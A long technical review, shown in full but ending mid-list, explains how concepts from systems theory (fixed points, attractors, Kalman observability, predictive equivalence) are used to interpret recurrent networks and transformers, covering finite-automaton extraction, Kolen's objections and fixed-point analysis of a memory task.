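# Interpreting the internal dynamics of trained neural networks with concepts from systems theory

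## States, trajectories and observability

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units. Each unit computes a number, its activation, from the network's inputs and other units' activations. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units until the network does a task well, but it produces no explanation of how the network does it. Researchers can record every activation at every step, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. Interpretability research tries to explain the network using such recordings. One branch uses tools from systems theory, the mathematics that engineers and physicists developed for things that change over time in response to inputs. Researchers in this branch treat the activations at one moment as a point in a space with one axis per unit, and the computation as the path that point follows.

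Recording such a path takes a few lines of code, but it is much harder to show that part of it represents something, such as the tone of a film review or a choice between two answers. Systems theory helps mainly because its definitions distinguish several claims that are easy to confuse.

### The state-space form

Engineers describe a system that moves in discrete steps with two equations:

x(t+1) = F(x(t), u(t))

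y(t) = G(x(t))

Here u(t) is the input at step t, x(t) is the state and y(t) is the output. F is the update rule, and G is the readout, which maps the state to the output. The sequence x(0), x(1), x(2), … is the state trajectory. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026), a survey of neural architectures, uses the same pair of equations for networks that process sequences.

The control theorist Rudolf Kalman informally defined a system's state as the least information about its past that suffices to predict the past's effect on the future. His 1963 paper, *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, took the idea from Newtonian mechanics, where the present positions and momenta of particles, together with future forces, determine all their later motion, regardless of how the particles reached those positions. A network's activations usually contain enough information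 to predict what the network will do next, but they seldom contain only the minimum needed.

Time corresponds to different things in different architectures. In a recurrent network, it is position in the text. The network reads one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and carries a vector of activations from each token to the next. In the standard form, given in *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026), the network multiplies the old vector and the new token each by its own weight matrix, adds the results and a constant, and squashes each entry of the sum into the range from −1 to 1. The update function F is the same at every step.

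In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the time steps can be either tokens or layers. If the steps are tokens, the state is the text so far, and it grows by one token at each step, which either the user supplies or the model generates. The model normally draws its next token at random from a probability distribution, so F is random unless the user always takes the most probable token. If the steps are layers, the text is fixed, and each layer adds an update to a running vector, the residual stream, at every position in the text. Nosrati and colleagues use the growing token sequence when they discuss prompts and the activations across layers when they discuss the model's interior.

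When the layers of an ordinary transformer are treated as time steps, F changes at every step because each layer has different weights. The steps stop after the last layer, so there is no long run for the trajectory to settle in. Each layer's update at one position also draws on the vectors at other positions, so the state in Kalman's sense is the whole array of vectors, although a plot of a "trajectory through the layers" often follows only one of them. A claim about a trajectory is therefore hard to interpret unless its author specifies what counts as a time step.

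### Fixed points, basins and decision regions

A network with one unit and no input can illustrate the remaining terms. Let x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t)), where tanh is a smooth function that maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. Starting at 0.1, the state moves to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and 0.94, then rises slowly to about 0.96 and stays there. This value is a fixed point, a state that the update leaves unchanged while the input is constant. The network has two other fixed points, at 0 and about −0.96.

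The fixed points at 0.96 and −0.96 are also attractors, because nearby trajectories approach them. The basin of an attractor is the set of starting states whose trajectories approach it. Every positive start is in the basin of 0.96, and every negative start is in the basin of −0.96. A state exactly at 0, the boundary between the basins, stays there, but any push, however small, sends it toward one of the attractors.

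The Jacobian distinguishes these cases. It is the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change in one set of activations affects another, such as how a change in the present state affects the next. With one unit, it is a single number. At 0 it equals 2, so a small disturbance doubles at each step. At 0.96 it is about 0.17, so a small disturbance shrinks to about a sixth of its size at each step. In a network with many units, small disturbances around a fixed point die out if all the eigenvalues of the matrix have magnitude below 1, and some disturbance grows if any eigenvalue has magnitude above 1. Researchers who study dynamics across layers also compute Jacobians between distant layers to measure how strongly an early activation affects a late one.

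An attractor can be a cycle of states as well as a single point. *On the Number of Observation Nodes in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Sun, Ching and Akutsu, 2026) gives the example of a network with four units that each take the value 0 or 1. The network's sixteen possible states form two fixed points and three cycles, of lengths two, four and eight, and the paper calls all five attractors. This is a limiting case because every state already belongs to an attractor, so no trajectory enters one from outside.

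A decision region is a part of state space in which every state gives the same output or ends at the same decision, so it depends on the readout. If the readout of the one-unit network is "yes" for states above 0 and "no" for states below, the decision regions coincide with the basins. If the threshold moves to 0.5, they no longer do, because a state of 0.3 gives "no" now and "yes" from the next step on. That state belongs to the "no" region if the regions are defined by the present answer, and to the "yes" region if they are defined by the final one.

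### Kalman's two tests

Observability is one of two properties of systems with inputs and outputs that Kalman began to develop in 1959. A system is observable if someone who knows its equations and inputs can determine its state from its outputs. A single output may not be enough because outputs are "many-to-one functions of the state," as Kalman (1968) put it in *Lectures on Controllability and Observability*. Different states can produce the same output at a given moment, and it may take later outputs to tell them apart.

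Linear systems have an exact test for observability. Without inputs, such a system can be written as x(t+1) = Ax(t) and y(t) = Cx(t), where A and C are matrices and the state x has n numbers. The outputs at successive steps are Cx(0), CAx(0), CA²x(0) and so on. Stacking the matrices C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ gives the observability matrix. The system is observable exactly when this matrix has rank n, meaning its n columns are linearly independent. Later outputs add no information about x(0), because Aⁿ and all higher powers of A are linear combinations of the lower powers.

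Consider a system with two state variables that decay independently. The first keeps 90 percent of its value at each step and the second keeps 50 percent, so A is the diagonal matrix with entries 0.9 and 0.5. The output is the first variable alone, so C = [1 0]. The observability matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0.9, 0), and its rank is 1 because its second column is zero. The starting states (1, 0) and (1, 7) both produce the outputs 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, so the second variable's starting value cannot be recovered from the outputs, however many steps are observed.

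Now let the output be the sum of the two variables, C = [1 1]. The rows become (1, 1) and (0.9, 0.5), and the rank is 2. Starting from (1, 7), the first two outputs are 8 and 4.4. The equations x₁ + x₂ = 8 and 0.9x₁ + 0.5x₂ = 4.4 have only one solution, (1, 7). One output channel is enough to recover both variables because they decay at different rates. If both kept 90 percent of their value at each step, the rows would be (1, 1) and (0.9, 0.9), the rank would fall back to 1, and only the sum would be recoverable.

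The rank test gives only a yes-or-no answer, which can mislead in practice. With rates of 0.9 and 0.899, the system passes the test, but an error of 0.01 in the second measurement shifts the estimate of the first variable by 10. Control engineers therefore also use Gramians, which measure how strongly each direction in state space affects the outputs.

A system is controllable if its inputs can drive the state to any chosen value. (In the 1968 lectures, Kalman calls this reachability and uses "controllability" for driving the state to zero. The two are equivalent whenever A is invertible, as it is here.) Adding an input to the example gives x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t). If the input feeds only the first variable, it cannot affect the second. If it feeds both equally, two steps are enough to reach any state. For example, starting from zero, the inputs 2.5 and then −1.25 bring the system to exactly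 (1, 0).

Experiments on a linear system's inputs and outputs can identify only the part that is both controllable and observable. Kalman proved this in 1963, along with the result that any such system splits into four parts according to whether each is controllable and whether it is observable. One of his examples is a circuit with an inductor and a capacitor. The applied voltage drives the sum of the circuit's two state variables, but this sum never affects the measured current. The difference between the variables does affect the current, but the voltage cannot change it. If the circuit starts at rest, it therefore behaves from the outside like a plain resistor, even when its internal state is changing.

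The nonlinearity of neural networks can help or hinder observability. Albertini and Sontag (1992), in *State Observability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied networks of the form x(t+1) = σ(Ax(t) + Bu(t)), y(t) = Cx(t), where σ squashes each unit's value. They call a network observable if, for any two different starting states, some sequence of inputs makes the outputs differ. Suppose a network has two units, each of which carries its full value to the next step. The output is their sum, and the input enters the first unit with weight 1 and the second with weight 2. Without squashing, the states (1, −1) and (0, 0) are indistinguishable. For example, an input of 2 gives an output of 6 from either. If σ is the logistic function, the same input gives 1.905 from the first state and 1.863 from the second. The sums no longer match because the amount by which squashing reduces a value depends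 on its size. Albertini and Sontag proved that this holds generally for a class of smooth squashing functions, provided that the inputs reach the units with suitably different weights.

Their proof does not apply to the ReLU, a popular activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The proof requires a kind of independence between scaled copies of the activation function, which the ReLU lacks because doubling its input doubles its output. Sun and colleagues show that in a ReLU network without inputs whose states can be any real numbers, an observer must measure at least half of the units to recover every starting state, because units that go to zero erase differences between states. In their four-unit network of zeros and ones, by contrast, units switch at a threshold, and five successive values of one unit identify all four starting values.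 Four successive values are not enough, because the starting states (0, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0) both produce 0, 1, 1, 0 in the measured unit and differ there only at the fifth step.

### Four things that "observable" can mean

Writers on neural networks use "observable" for Kalman's property and for at least three others. The two-variable system can show how these differ if its input is given a meaning. Suppose that u(t) is 1 when the network reads a positive word, −1 when it reads a negative word and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that both units receive the input equally and that the output is the first unit alone. Each unit then keeps a running total of the text's tone in which earlier words count for less, and their influence fades faster in the second unit.

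The second unit is unobservable in the control-theoretic sense because overwriting its tally with 100 would change no later output, even though anyone who knows the words can calculate what the tally should be. It is observable in the everyday sense, since a researcher with access to the program can record its activation at every step. It is also observable in the sense of being decodable. A probe, which is a map that researchers fit from recorded activations to a variable of interest, would recover the recent tone of the text from it without error.

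The last sense is causal use. A network uses its encoding of a variable if changing that encoding changes the network's behaviour as a change in the variable should. Researchers test this by intervention, in which they overwrite, remove or copy in activations and observe the effect on behaviour. Adding 1 to the first unit raises the following outputs by 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, exactly as one more positive word would have done. Adding 1 to the second unit does not change the outputs, so the second unit fails again. A probe decodes both tallies perfectly, so an analyst cannot determine from its accuracy which one the network uses. This is the main limitation of decoding, though there are others.

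These senses are logically related in some ways. If a direction in state space fails Kalman's test, no output ever depends on it, so it has no causal role in producing the network's outputs. Passing the test shows only that the direction affects some output under some input. The effect may be faint, and it may have nothing to do with the variable an analyst has in mind.

In brains, too, activity that researchers can record may have little effect on other areas. *Neuroscience out of control* (Kao and Hennequin, 2019), a review for neuroscientists, describes recordings from two visual areas of macaque monkeys. A small set of directions in the first area's activity predicted activity in the second. Other, "private" directions made up a sizeable share of the first area's variation but had little influence on the second, so the amount of activity was a poor guide to its effect.

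A state that produces no output at one moment can still affect later output. When a monkey prepares a movement, its neural activity lies largely outside the directions that drive the muscles, but in the view Kao and Hennequin describe, this activity sets the starting point for the movement that follows. Similarly, in the two-variable system with C = [1 1], the state (1, −1) gives an output of 0 now and 0.4 one step later.

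Work on language models often combines decoding with intervention. One method in the survey by Nosrati and colleagues fits a linear probe at each layer to score an attribute of the text, and defines a range of acceptable scores. While the model runs, the method checks each layer's activations and, when a score falls outside the range, adds the smallest correction that brings it back. The mathematical guarantee covers only the probe's score. Experiments must test whether the text also changes as intended, and their results are the evidence that bears on causal use.

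The wider literature uses the terminology even more loosely. Garzon and Botelho (1993), in *Observability of Neural Network Behavior*, call a network observable when computer simulations of it reflect its true dynamics despite rounding errors. Kalman first used "observability" to mean that the present state can be recovered from past outputs, but by 1968 he used it to mean that a state can be recovered from the outputs that follow it. Kalman's earlier property can hold almost trivially for a language model whose state is the tokens in its context window. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (2024) shows that once the model's own output has filled the window, that output contains the whole state.

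### Predictive equivalence

Kalman informally defined a state as the least information that predicts the future, and a vector of activations usually contains more than that. In the late 1950s, John Myhill and Anil Nerode developed an exact way to remove the excess in automata theory, the study of abstract machines that step between states. Two input histories are equivalent if any sequence of later inputs would produce the same outputs after either history. Each class of equivalent histories is one state. In the 1968 lectures, Kalman made this his main definition of the state set, for engineering systems as well as for automata.

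Suppose a machine reads a binary number one digit at a time and reports after each digit whether the number so far is divisible by three. The histories 1 and 100 (one and four) are equivalent because both leave remainder 1, so the machine's reports will agree whatever digits follow. The histories 1 and 10 (one and two) are not equivalent, because a further 1 turns the first into three and the second into five. There are three equivalence classes, one for each remainder. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a finite automaton can do a yes-or-no task of this kind exactly when the number of classes is finite, and the smallest such automaton has one state per class. That automaton is unique apart from the names of its states.

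A recurrent network that did this task without error might have a hundred units and never pass through the same point in activation space twice. Its activations would still fall into three classes, and knowing the class would be enough to predict its answers. An analyst can therefore look for these three classes. Decision regions are not enough to distinguish them, because the output has only two values and the "no" region contains two of the classes.

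A system can have far more distinguishable states than output values. In one of Kalman's examples, the state is a number between 0 and 1. Each step doubles the number and drops the whole part, and the output is 0 if the state is below one half and 1 otherwise. The output divides the states into only two regions, but no two states are equivalent, because the successive outputs are the state's binary digits in order. For example, the states 0.3 and 0.4 both give 0 and then 1, but their outputs differ at the third step.

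A system is observable, in Albertini and Sontag's sense, when no two of its states are predictively equivalent. If a system is not observable, predictive equivalence groups together states that produce the same outputs. In the example with C = [1 0], all states with the same first variable form one class. Kalman remarked in 1963 that his theorem about linear systems and Edward Moore's theorem about finite automata concern the same abstract facts.

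The definition of equivalent states covers every possible future input, but an experimenter can test only a sample. It also requires identical outputs, while a language model outputs probabilities, which almost never match exactly. Analysts therefore test a finite set of continuations and tolerate small differences in output, so a claim that two network states are equivalent remains a hypothesis that another continuation could refute.

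### The question and its nine cases

To show that a region, direction or fixed point in a recorded trajectory represents a variable or a decision, an analyst needs evidence beyond the trajectory's shape. That evidence has to come from the predictions that a state supports and from how behaviour changes when someone alters the state.

The earlier of the nine relevant cases involve networks small enough to analyze in detail. From the 1990s on, researchers extracted finite automata from recurrent networks, in effect testing whether clusters of activations match classes of predictive equivalence. Others used fixed points to explain a network trained on a memory task. Networks that make context-dependent decisions are harder to interpret because different mechanisms can produce similar trajectories. Researchers have also studied whether a text classifier's state holds a running tally of evidence,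 much like the state of the toy system above.

A hidden Markov model is a random process driven by a condition that nobody sees directly. For transformers trained on such processes, researchers can work out mathematically in advance what an ideal predictor should keep track of, then look for that quantity in the activations. Researchers have also taken up Kalman's own questions by applying measures of controllability and observability to trained networks, and by examining whether a language model's internal state can be recovered from its text.

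The remaining two are the trajectories of language models from layer to layer, where depth plays the role of time, and the models of 2026 that reason in hidden states. When such a model does not write out its intermediate steps, its text is not enough to follow the reasoning, and an analyst has to work from the states themselves.

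## Finite automata extracted from recurrent networks

A formal language is a set of strings over a fixed alphabet, such as all strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s. A language is regular if some finite automaton recognises it, meaning that the automaton reads any string symbol by symbol and ends in an accepting state exactly when the string belongs to the language. Around 1990, researchers used regular languages to test interpretations of networks against a known answer. They could train a recurrent network on strings that an automaton had labelled, then look for that automaton's states in the network's activations.

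### Cutting the state space into cells

Several groups did this at about the same time, among them Watrous and Kuhn (1991), in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*. The best-known procedure is that of Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*. Their networks have N state units with activations between 0 and 1, and the update is

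Sᵢ(t+1) = σ( Σⱼ Σₖ Wᵢⱼₖ Sⱼ(t) Iₖ(t) )

where σ is the logistic function, Sⱼ is the activation of unit j, and Iₖ is 1 if the current symbol is symbol k and 0 otherwise. Only one input is on at a time, so each symbol in effect selects its own weight matrix. Reading a 0 applies one fixed map to the state, and reading a 1 applies another. After the last symbol, one unit serves as the output and should be on if the string belongs to the language.

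To extract an automaton, the method divides the range of each of the network's N units into q equal intervals, which splits the state space into q^N cells. Starting from the cell containing the network's initial state, it feeds in each symbol and records which cell the network enters. If the cell is new, it becomes a new automaton state. Otherwise, the transition leads to an existing state. When no new cells appear, a standard algorithm merges states that would produce the same outputs for every subsequent input sequence.

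Giles and colleagues tested the procedure on a random ten-state automaton that a program generated and kept hidden from them. They trained four networks on the first 1,000 strings in alphabetical order, and three learned the task. Different values of q produced different automata, many with more than 100 states, but the same ten-state automaton came from one network at q = 2 and from another at q = 2, 3 and 4. The researchers guessed that this was the hidden automaton, and they were right. It correctly classified all 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, whereas the networks misclassified a few, usually less than 1 percent.

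An automaton that is right where the network is wrong is useful to anyone who wants the grammar, but it does not describe the network exactly. The procedure always produces a deterministic automaton, because it follows only the first trajectory to enter each cell and ignores later ones that might lead elsewhere. The result can depend on the order in which the procedure tries the symbols, and Omlin and Giles (1996) noted that their clustering algorithm could extract different automata from a single network.

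### Kolen's two objections

In *Fool's Gold* (1993), the computer scientist John Kolen argued that such automata could be illusions. He started from the definition of a state by predictive equivalence, which treats states with the same future as one state. Merging cells with the same future is consistent with this definition, but the merging step cannot detect a cell that contains states with different futures.

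Kolen's example is a network of three tanh units without inputs. Its output is A when the first unit is below zero and B otherwise. He started it from 1,000 points within a ball of radius 0.01, all of which gave the output A. One step later they all gave B. At the seventh step the points lay on both sides of the output boundary, so some gave A and others B, and by the fiftieth step they had spread over the whole attractor. This is called sensitivity to initial conditions, in which nearby states separate exponentially but stay within the attractor.

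Using smaller cells only delays the problem. In the previous section's example, where a number doubles at each step and keeps only its fractional part, a cell of width 0.001 grows to cover the entire state space in ten steps. An analyst who treated the cell as one automaton state would see it lead to different outputs at different times, and might conclude that a deterministic system was random. However, Kolen's network performs no task, so it shows that recurrent networks can behave this way but not how often training produces such behaviour.

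His second objection, which he developed with Jordan Pollack as "the observers' paradox", concerns the choice of regions. Suppose an observer samples the position of a white dot on a turning bicycle wheel at regular intervals, writing r if the dot is in the right half and l if it is in the left. If a turn takes exactly ten samples, the record repeats rrrrrlllll. At other speeds the two runs in a turn may differ in length by one, so every turn has the form rⁿlⁿ, rⁿlⁿ⁺¹ or rⁿ⁺¹lⁿ, where rⁿ means n r's in a row.

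Together, these "sentences" from wheels of many speeds form a language. To recognise it, a machine must store the number of r's it has read, and no finite automaton can do so because that number has no upper limit. The language is context-free, one level above regular in the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks languages by the kind of memory needed to recognise them. If the observer of the same wheels instead divides the circle into three regions, r, c and l, the sentences consist of three runs whose lengths differ by at most one, and the language is context-sensitive, one level above context-free.

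The paradox is weaker than it appears. In the two-region version, any one wheel produces at most three different sentences, which a finite automaton can easily recognise, so the extra complexity comes from pooling the wheels. A trained network also has its own readout, which fixes at least one boundary. The objection applies more directly when analysts subdivide the state space further, using a grid or clustering algorithm unrelated to the readout.

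### Clusters without training

Well-separated clusters in a network's states may not result from training. Axel Cleeremans, David Servan-Schreiber and James McClelland trained a recurrent network to predict the next symbol in strings from the Reber grammar, a small automaton that psychologists use to study implicit learning. The network's states formed clusters that reflected the preceding symbols, and the researchers credited this to training. Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, tried the same grammar on a network with two state units and untrained random weights. When he ran all Reber strings of up to eight symbols through it, the states also formed clusters, based on the last two symbols. In a Reber string, the last two symbols determine the state of the grammar, so the clusters matched the grammar's states too.

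A network with a single unit shows how this happens. Let its state x lie between 0 and 1. Reading the symbol a replaces x with 0.3x, and reading b replaces it with 0.3x + 0.7. Wherever x starts, it lies between 0 and 0.3 after an a, and between 0.7 and 1 after a b. A second symbol shrinks each of these intervals and moves it, which gives four:

| Last two symbols, in order | Range of x |
|---|---|
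| aa | 0 to 0.09 |
| ba | 0.21 to 0.30 |
| ab | 0.70 to 0.79 |
| bb | 0.91 to 1 |

Gaps separate all four ranges, so a clustering algorithm would easily find them. Grouping states by the last three symbols gives eight clusters, each 0.027 wide. The network is untrained, and the clusters form because each map pulls all states closer together and the two maps send them to different places. Kolen took this explanation from the theory of iterated function systems, which studies the effect of applying a fixed set of maps to a space in varying order.

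These clusters can be mistaken for learned states only if the task depends on recent symbols. Suppose the task is instead to report whether a string contains an even number of b's. The strings ab and bab require different answers, but if x starts at 0.5, they lead to 0.745 and 0.777, which are both in the ab cluster. As strings grow longer, a readout would have to separate ever smaller intervals to give the right answer. Two clean clusters in a network trained on this task would therefore be much better evidence of learning than clusters in a network trained on the Reber grammar.

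Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, turned Kolen's observation into a general bound. Consider a network of N units with activations between 0 and 1, in which reading any symbol multiplies the distance between two states by at most C, where C is below 1. Two histories that share their last k symbols then lead to states at most Cᵏ√N apart. With 16 units and C = 0.3, five shared symbols bring the states within 0.01 of each other. Training usually starts from small random weights, which produce this kind of contraction. An untrained network therefore groups histories by their last few symbols, much as a Markov model does when it predicts the next symbol.

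Tiňo and colleagues measured how useful this sorting is. They ran a sequence through an untrained network, grouped its states into at most 300 clusters, counted which symbol followed each cluster, and used the counts to predict a test sequence. The score was the average surprise per symbol, where 0 is perfect and 1 is equivalent to guessing uniformly among the four symbols. On a sequence recorded from a chaotic laser, clusters from untrained networks scored 0.17 and trained networks scored 0.14, so training added little. The second sequence had nested structure, in which the second half of each string mirrors the first, and no predictor with a fixed, finite memory can fully learn it. On this sequence, the untrained clusters scored 0.68 and the trained networks 0.52, near the best possible score of about 0.48.

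Kolen had concluded that analysts learn nothing useful from such clusters about how a network processes information. Tiňo and colleagues disagreed because the clusters predict what comes next. Under either view, the experiments give analysts reason to run the same analysis on an untrained network and attribute only the difference to training.

### What exact finite-state computation requires

Kolen showed that a clustering algorithm can extract an automaton that the network does not implement. Casey (1996) proved in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation* that a network that robustly computes like a finite automaton must have separate regions of state space for the different states of the minimal automaton. Computation is robust in this sense if the network still gives the right answers when a small amount of noise disturbs its state at every step.

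The minimal automaton merges predictively equivalent states, so any two of its states produce different outputs for at least one continuation of the input. If noise could turn the network's version of one state into its version of the other, the network would sometimes produce the wrong output for that continuation. The regions representing the two states must therefore lie apart, and each must be thick enough to absorb the noise.

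The theorem also constrains the attractors. Take the machine from the previous section that checks whether a binary number is divisible by three. Appending a 0 doubles the number, so remainder 0 stays at 0, while remainders 1 and 2 alternate. A robust network that reads an endless run of 0s must therefore have two attractors that an analyst can look for: one inside its region for remainder 0 and another that alternates between the other two regions.

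For robust networks, this answers Kolen's first objection. The state may still move chaotically within a region, but it cannot cross a boundary that affects the output. Casey also showed that the grid method of Giles and colleagues finds the correct automaton in such a network if the grid cells are small enough.

Trained networks do not always meet the condition. Omlin and Giles (1996) pointed out in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* that networks trained to imitate automata can deteriorate on long strings because their internal states are unstable. They showed how to set the weights by hand to keep the states stable. In *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction*, Das and Mozer built a clustering step into training to make discrete states form. Modern training methods do not remove the difficulty. In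 *Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata and Recurrent Networks, Revisited*, Marzen and Crutchfield (2022) tested several kinds of predictor, including the LSTM, a widely used recurrent design, on data from known random automata. Even after optimisation, the predictors tended to fall about 5 percent short of the best possible accuracy.

An analyst therefore needs a way to test whether a network behaves like a finite automaton. Blair and Pollack (1995) devised one in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*. They first use the network's own readout to divide the reachable states into two regions, accepted and rejected, which removes much of the analyst's freedom to choose the regions, the source of the observers' paradox. If reading the same symbol takes two states in one region to different regions, they split that region and repeat the check. If the splitting stops, the regions are the states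 of a finite automaton that matches the network exactly, and if it never stops, the network's language is not regular.

A computer can carry out this splitting only on a finite grid of states, where it always stops. Blair and Pollack therefore used two grids and compared the sizes of the automata. As the grid becomes finer, the size should settle if the network is regular and keep growing if it is not. They trained networks with two state units on seven small languages that Masaru Tomita introduced as a benchmark. The table gives the number of states in each automaton after the network had learned its training strings.

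| Language | Smallest correct automaton | 200 × 200 grid | 500 × 500 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 341 | 881 |
| 3 | 5 | 272 | 808 |
| 4 | 4 | 2,052 | 7,248 |
| 5 | 4 | 21 | 7 |
| 6 | 3 | 7,123 | 39,200 |
| 7 | 5 | 264 | 806 |

Five of the seven networks had learned their training strings without becoming finite automata. With more training, the networks for languages 4 and 6 became finite automata, and extraction gave the smallest correct automaton for each. The other three had not done so after 10,000 passes through the data. The network for language 4 changed abruptly between one pass and the next, when its weights moved by a total of only 0.004 and the extracted automaton shrank from 2,564 states to 4.

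Network 5 had learned a regular language, and the splitting procedure found an automaton with seven states, although a plot of the network's states shows no obvious clusters. Kolen's random networks had clear clusters but had learned nothing. The presence or absence of visible clusters is therefore not a reliable sign of whether a network has learned a regular language.

Grids also become impractical as networks grow, since even two intervals per unit give more than a million cells with 20 units. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) avoids this problem with L*, Dana Angluin's algorithm for learning an automaton from queries. In a membership query, the network classifies a particular string as inside or outside the language. L* appends a set of endings to each string and treats two strings as the same state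 until some ending leads the network to classify them differently, so it tests predictive equivalence directly.

L* also requires a check that its current automaton is correct for all strings, which a network cannot provide directly. Weiss and colleagues instead compare the automaton with a coarse division of the network's state space. When the two disagree on a string, they run the network on it to find out which is wrong. If the automaton is wrong, the string serves as a counterexample for L*. Otherwise, the division is too coarse and they refine it. The method can handle large state vectors because it divides the space only where a disagreement requires it. Finding no disagreement does not prove the automaton correct, because the division may still be too coarse to reveal an error.

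### Counting without finite states

Some networks that fail the test for regularity have learned a systematic method that no finite automaton can carry out. The standard example is a network trained to predict the next symbol in strings from the language aⁿbⁿ (ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on). The network cannot predict when the first b will come, but after that it should predict each remaining b and then the a that begins the next string.

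In *Representation Beyond Finite States*, Wiles, Blair and Bodén describe how networks with two state units solve this. While the network reads a's, its state approaches a fixed point, alternating from one side of it to the other. The first b moves the state close to a second, repelling fixed point, and each further b moves it farther away. After the last b, the state crosses the boundary beyond which the readout predicts an a.

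The network stores the count as the distance of its state from the fixed point. Suppose the distance starts at 1, halves with each a and doubles with each b, and the readout predicts an a once the distance exceeds 0.75. After three a's the distance is 1/8. The b's then bring it to 1/4, 1/2 and 1, so the network correctly predicts an a after the third b. In one trained network, the relevant eigenvalues of the Jacobian were −0.775 at the attracting point and −1.36 at the repelling one. Because both are negative, the state switches sides at each step. Their product is about 1.05, so the growth nearly cancels the shrinkage.

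The same mechanism extends to aⁿbⁿcⁿ, a context-sensitive language. While the network reads the b's, it counts down in one direction of the state space and counts up in another, so that it can match the c's against the second count. This language is one level above aⁿbⁿ in the Chomsky hierarchy, but the network requires only one more matched pair of eigenvalues to process it.

This is consistent with Casey's theorem, because the counter is not robust to noise. In the halving example, seven a's reduce the distance to less than 0.01, and noise of that size would destroy the count. With limited precision, any such network is technically a finite automaton with an enormous number of states. Wiles and colleagues argue that the dynamical description is still better, because it explains how the networks generalise. Many networks trained on strings with n up to 11 also predicted n = 12 and 13 correctly,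 and one was correct up to n = 18. An automaton with separate states for the training strings would have stopped at 11. The dynamical description predicts that networks will succeed on strings slightly longer than those in training and gradually fail as the strings get longer.

This counter also shows a limit of looking for attractors. The state encodes the count only while it is moving toward or away from a fixed point, so the count would be lost if the state settled.

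### Extraction from transformers

A transformer carries no fixed-size state vector from one token to the next, so it is less obvious where an automaton's state would be. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) studied a small model that writes down its intermediate steps. It reads a sequence of elements from a 60-element mathematical group, such as the even permutations of five objects, and writes the running product after each one. An automaton for the task needs 60 states, one for each possible product.

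Copying activations from one prompt into another with a different answer affected the answer most when the activations came from the feed-forward blocks in the model's last layers, so these blocks help cause the output. In these blocks, two prompts that led to the same product activated almost the same neurons, while prompts that led to different products activated almost entirely different ones.

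The neurons compute the automaton's next state, but the text the model writes stores that state from step to step. When Zhang and colleagues changed the most recent product the model had written, its accuracy on the next step fell to about 2 percent, while errors in earlier products made almost no difference. The model also stops matching the automaton on longer sequences. After training on sequences of up to 20 elements, it was right on 99 percent of sequences of length 20, 53 percent at length 23 and none at length 30. A true automaton for the task works at any length, as did an LSTM that Zhang and colleagues trained for comparison.

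Kolen's question about untrained networks also applies to transformers. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models with four hidden states. He sorted the activations into four clusters and measured how far the transitions between clusters departed from the true transitions between hidden states, where 0 is a perfect match. When each token gave strong clues to the hidden state, training made little difference. The trained models scored 0.114 and an untrained transformer scored 0.120, while shuffled cluster labels scored 0.379. Training helped more when the clues were weaker, with a score of 0.221 against 0.271 without training. With very weak clues, the trained models did no better than random labels.

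X also replaced activations in the trained models with those from other sequences. In the easy condition, a replacement from a different cluster changed the output distribution about 27 times as much as one from the same cluster. The clusters therefore mattered to the trained models' behaviour, even though untrained models have similar ones. This fits Kolen's 1994 suggestion that training adjusts the readout to clusters that the architecture already provides.

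A transformer that does not write out its steps may never compute the automaton's intermediate states. It could work through T steps one at a time, using a number of layers proportional to T, but *Learning through Internalization* (2026) explains that shortcuts need only about log T layers. Each symbol defines a map from states to states, and a model can combine these maps over pairs of symbols, then groups of four, then groups of eight, so three rounds cover eight symbols. Both methods give the same final answers, but in a model that uses the shortcut, a search for the state after the fifth symbol could find nothing. An automaton extracted only from a model's answers therefore does not show which method the model uses.

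Such an automaton may not even describe the network's answers fully. In *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, da Silva and Yovine (2026) examined a transformer that an earlier researcher had trained to recognise balanced brackets. The existing extraction method, which queries the model only on balanced strings and assumes that it rejects all others, recovered the exact two-rule grammar of balanced brackets. When they changed the method to query the model on unbalanced strings as well, the model accepted in 9,535 of 12,001 such queries.

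## A memory network explained by its fixed points

An extracted automaton lists a network's states and transitions but does not explain how the network's equations keep it in one state or move it to another. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, explained this for a network trained on the three-bit flip-flop, a small memory task.

The task has three channels, each with one input and one output. Each input is zero except for brief pulses of +1 or −1 at random times. Each output must show the sign of the latest pulse on its own channel and ignore pulses on the other two. If the latest pulses on the three channels were +1, −1 and +1, the outputs should stay at those values until a new pulse changes one of them. The network therefore has to store one of 2³ = 8 combinations of signs as its current memory.

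Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units that started with random connections. Training changed only the weights from the units to the three outputs, which fed back into the network. The procedure did not specify how the network should store a memory.

### Finding the points where the state stands still

An analyst can find stable fixed points by letting a network run until it stops moving. This does not work for unstable ones, because the state moves away from them. Sussillo and Barak therefore turned the search into a minimisation problem. For a network with the update h(t+1) = F(h(t), u(t)), let

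q(h) = ½‖F(h, u) − h‖²

with the input u held constant. The difference F(h, u) − h is the step that the state is about to take, so q is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else. (Their own network ran in continuous time, where the state's velocity replaces the step.) The analysis then has four steps:

1. Run the network on the task, pick many states from its trajectories, and minimise q starting from each of them.
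2. Remove duplicates and compute the Jacobian at each solution.
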